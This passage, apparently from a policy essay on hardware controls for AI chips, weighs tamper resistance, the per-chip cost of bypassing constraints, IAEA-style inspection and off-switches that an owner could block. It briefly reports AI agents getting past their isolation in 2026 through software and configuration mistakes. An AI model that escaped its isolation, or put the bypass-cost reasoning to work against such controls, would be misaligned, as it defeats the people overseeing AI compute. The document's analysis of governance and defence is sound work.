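Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two packages designed to resist a well-funded opponent with unsupervised access, both for verifying treaties. One was a set of missile sensors that was never deployed. The other was a seismic sensor for monitoring nuclear test bans, sealed in a steel tube and set in concrete at the bottom of a drill hole. Its seismometers would probably detect anyone digging towards it. AI chips cannot be protected this way because they need cooling and repairs.

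The 1996 verdict is partly out of date. It was based on smartcards with little protection and on the Dallas chip. Anderson later failed to break the IBM 4758's enclosure, which shows that a good enclosure can defeat skilled academics, but not that it would stop a state laboratory. A senior official at a military agency who read a draft told Anderson and Kuhn that designers can "at most" impose cost and delay on a capable opponent.

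Anderson and Kuhn still saw a use for tamper resistance. They advised designing systems so that losing a moderate number of devices is not a disaster, keeping the number of universal secrets small, and paying hostile experts to test the result. They also describe pay-TV subscribers who taped over an electrical contact on their cards so that a broadcast signal could not switch off channels they had stopped paying for. An off-switch for AI chips that waits for a command has the same weakness, because the chip's owner could block the command.

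### Making a bypass cost more than compliance

If hardware can only make circumvention more expensive, its designers need to know how expensive is enough. According to Ansari, a 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, found that the H100's security features did not protect the GPU itself from physical attack, and that existing protections made circumvention gradually more expensive without preventing it. From this, Ansari derives a test for companies and non-state groups, which is that getting round a constraint should cost more than complying with it.

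In a 2024 report, CNAS said that how strong a constraint needs to be depends on the setting, and proposed strengthening constraints in stages. Manufacturers would start with firmware licences for chips going to risky destinations, then make chips tamper-evident, and harden them further in later generations. CNAS also wanted the American government to offer a public prize for finding security flaws in AI chips already on sale. In a working paper that December, CNAS (2024) suggested exempting chips with an agreed set of security features from new export restrictions, as a commercial incentive.

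People who worked on these reports have since called for stronger protection. Onni Aarne, a co-author of the CNAS report, wrote with Petrie in 2025 that a guarantee processor must be secure against attacks that don't open the device, because those scale, and resistant to attacks that open it. O'Gara and colleagues, working with Kulp, called strong anti-tamper techniques essential, possibly including against states, and thought that confidence might have to be "extremely high" before governments relaxed export controls. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists anti-tamper hardware and enforcing limits on computing among the problems still to solve. Its many authors include Aarne and his CNAS co-author Tim Fist, though the paper notes that authorship does not mean agreement with every point.

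The CNAS incentive makes O'Gara's warning more pressing. If a government allows exports because it trusts a constraint, more chips reach buyers who would gain from breaking it. Security that was adequate when the constraint backed up an export ban may be too weak once the constraint replaces the ban.

### A hypothetical price per chip

Suppose an attacker spends $10 million finding a way around a constraint and wants to unlock 10,000 chips. That is $1,000 a chip. If unlocking each chip takes another $500 of work, the total is $1,500 a chip. If it takes $20,000, perhaps because someone has to open an enclosure and repair it, the total is $21,000. These figures are invented, and the table shows how the cost per chip changes with the number of chips.

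| Hypothetical cost of unlocking each further chip | Total per chip, 10,000 chips | Total per chip, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $21,000 | $20,100 |
| $500 | $1,500 | $600 |
| Almost nothing (a class break) | $1,000 | $100 |

If the chip sells for $40,000 (another assumed round number, since real prices depend on the model and the size of the order), the cheaper bypass adds about 4% to its price and the more expensive one adds just over half. A class break removes the second part of the cost, so the total per chip keeps falling as the attacker unlocks more chips. An owner who downloads someone else's published attack doesn't pay the $10 million either.

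The price of a chip is only a rough guide to what its owner will pay for a bypass, because the cost of complying depends on the rule. If the rule requires a $2,000 licence fee, the $21,000 bypass is a bad deal and the $1,500 one is tempting. Under a licensing scheme in the RAND report, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. A buyer who is banned from getting a licence therefore loses nearly the whole value of the chip, and even the $21,000 bypass is worth paying for. Hardware that is strong enough to collect a fee can be too weak to enforce an export ban.

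Petrie's off-switch design has to resist a secret project with a billion-dollar budget. The more expensive bypass would cost that project $210 million, or about a fifth of its budget. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that using thousands of blocks reverses the usual problem of computer security, in which the defender has to win every time and the attacker only once. In the cost model, the extra blocks raise the cost of bypassing each additional chip, unless all the blocks share a flaw.

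A tamper response can also raise the attacker's cost per chip, even if it often fails. Suppose a $500 attack triggers the response, which destroys the chip, one time in three. The attacker then needs three chips, on average, to get two working ones. Each success costs $750 in work and $20,000 for half a ruined chip. Adding the share of the $10 million brings the total to $21,750, compared with $1,500 if the response never worked. For a designer, this is probably cheaper than building a barrier that costs $20,000 to defeat, as long as false alarms are rare.

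### Tampering that inspectors can detect

Ansari doesn't expect the cost test to work against states, which can pay almost any price for a few chips. For them he proposes a test modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency keeps accounts of declared material, sends inspectors, watches sites remotely, takes environmental samples and uses satellite images. Under Ansari's test, a state might succeed in attacking its own chips, but the attack would leave evidence that inspectors could later find in the chips or in gaps in a register.

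An attack that takes a lot of work on each chip also gives inspectors more time to detect it. If altering a chip takes one technician a day, 1,000 technicians would need 100 days to alter 100,000 chips. An inspector who arrived after 30 days would find 30% of them altered, and checking ten chips at random would expose the tampering 97% of the time if the damage always showed. A firmware attack that worked on every chip of the same type would still leave nothing for the inspector to find.

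Ansari lists several ways the nuclear comparison fails. Chips aren't radioactive, so border sensors can't pick them up. The IAEA depends on the consent of the states it inspects and can't switch off their facilities, and the system took decades to build. The most serious difference is that a trained AI model is a file. Inspectors who find diverted uranium may still be able to secure it, but a state that has finished a forbidden training run can copy the model, and proving the tampering won't remove the copies. Late detection is therefore less useful for AI than for nuclear material.

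Inspectors could shorten the delay with evidence from outside the chips, such as power use, since a large training run draws a lot of power for weeks. But Ansari notes that climate models and other scientific computing can look similar on a power meter, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough when a developer wants to prove what its chips have already done, but not when a state promises not to do something in the future. In that case they want the enclosure to disable the chip when someone breaks in, because otherwise the state could remove the guarantee processor when the promise became inconvenient. Their disagreement with Ansari is about owners who no longer care about being caught, such as a state that has decided to leave the treaty.

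### If AI makes flaws cheaper to find

The $10 million in the example pays for skilled people to look for a flaw, and AI systems may be able to do some of that work. Outsiders can't easily measure the direct effect on AI chips because so much of the firmware is secret. Ansari cites a study in which an automated tool rediscovered flaws in TEEs for small devices that people had previously found only by hand. The tool used symbolic analysis, which is older than today's AI models, and rediscovering a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. The AI agents that got past their isolation in 2026 are more relevant, but they did so through mistakes in software and configuration, which falls short of defeating a GPU's signed firmware.

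In the cost model, cheaper discovery of flaws does the most damage to constraints that software alone can defeat. If AI cut the cost of finding the flaw from $10 million to $1 million, the $21,000 bypass would fall to $20,100, a saving of about 4%. The $1,500 bypass would fall to $600, and a class break would fall from $1,000 to $100.

A cheaper search for flaws would also make attacks worthwhile for smaller attackers. If each chip is worth $40,000 and takes $500 of work, an attacker who spends $10 million on the search breaks even at about 250 chips, and one who spends $1 million breaks even at about 25. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a framework published by RAND, describes the same effect for AI capabilities in general. Once a frontier developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, and more people find it worth having. This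 presumably applies to finding firmware flaws, so a tool that only a few laboratories have today could later reach the owners of constrained chips.

Some of the flaws in the opening table look well suited to automated searching. AMD had used an example key printed in a public standard, and Supermicro's controllers trusted a table that an attacker could edit. Anyone who read the code and documents closely enough could have seen both mistakes. But EUCLEAK and the RP2350 attacks needed a person with a probe, a laser or a power supply. AI might still speed up the analysis that follows, the stage at which NCC Group ran out of time when it tried to repeat Roche's work.

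Defenders can use the same tools, and the manufacturer also has the source code and can search for flaws before the chip goes on sale. Searching early matters most for the read-only start-up code. Publishing the guarantee processor's design, as Petrie and Aarne want, would let outsiders search too. It would be safest to publish it before manufacture, when mistakes are still cheap to fix.

After a chip is sold, the advantage shifts towards the attacker. Anyone who compares a firmware update with the old version can see roughly where the flaw was, and AI could shorten the time between the fix and a working attack on chips that haven't been updated. A licence shorter than the three months suggested for flexHEG would give an owner less time to use the attack, but would make the chips depend more heavily on whoever issues the licences.
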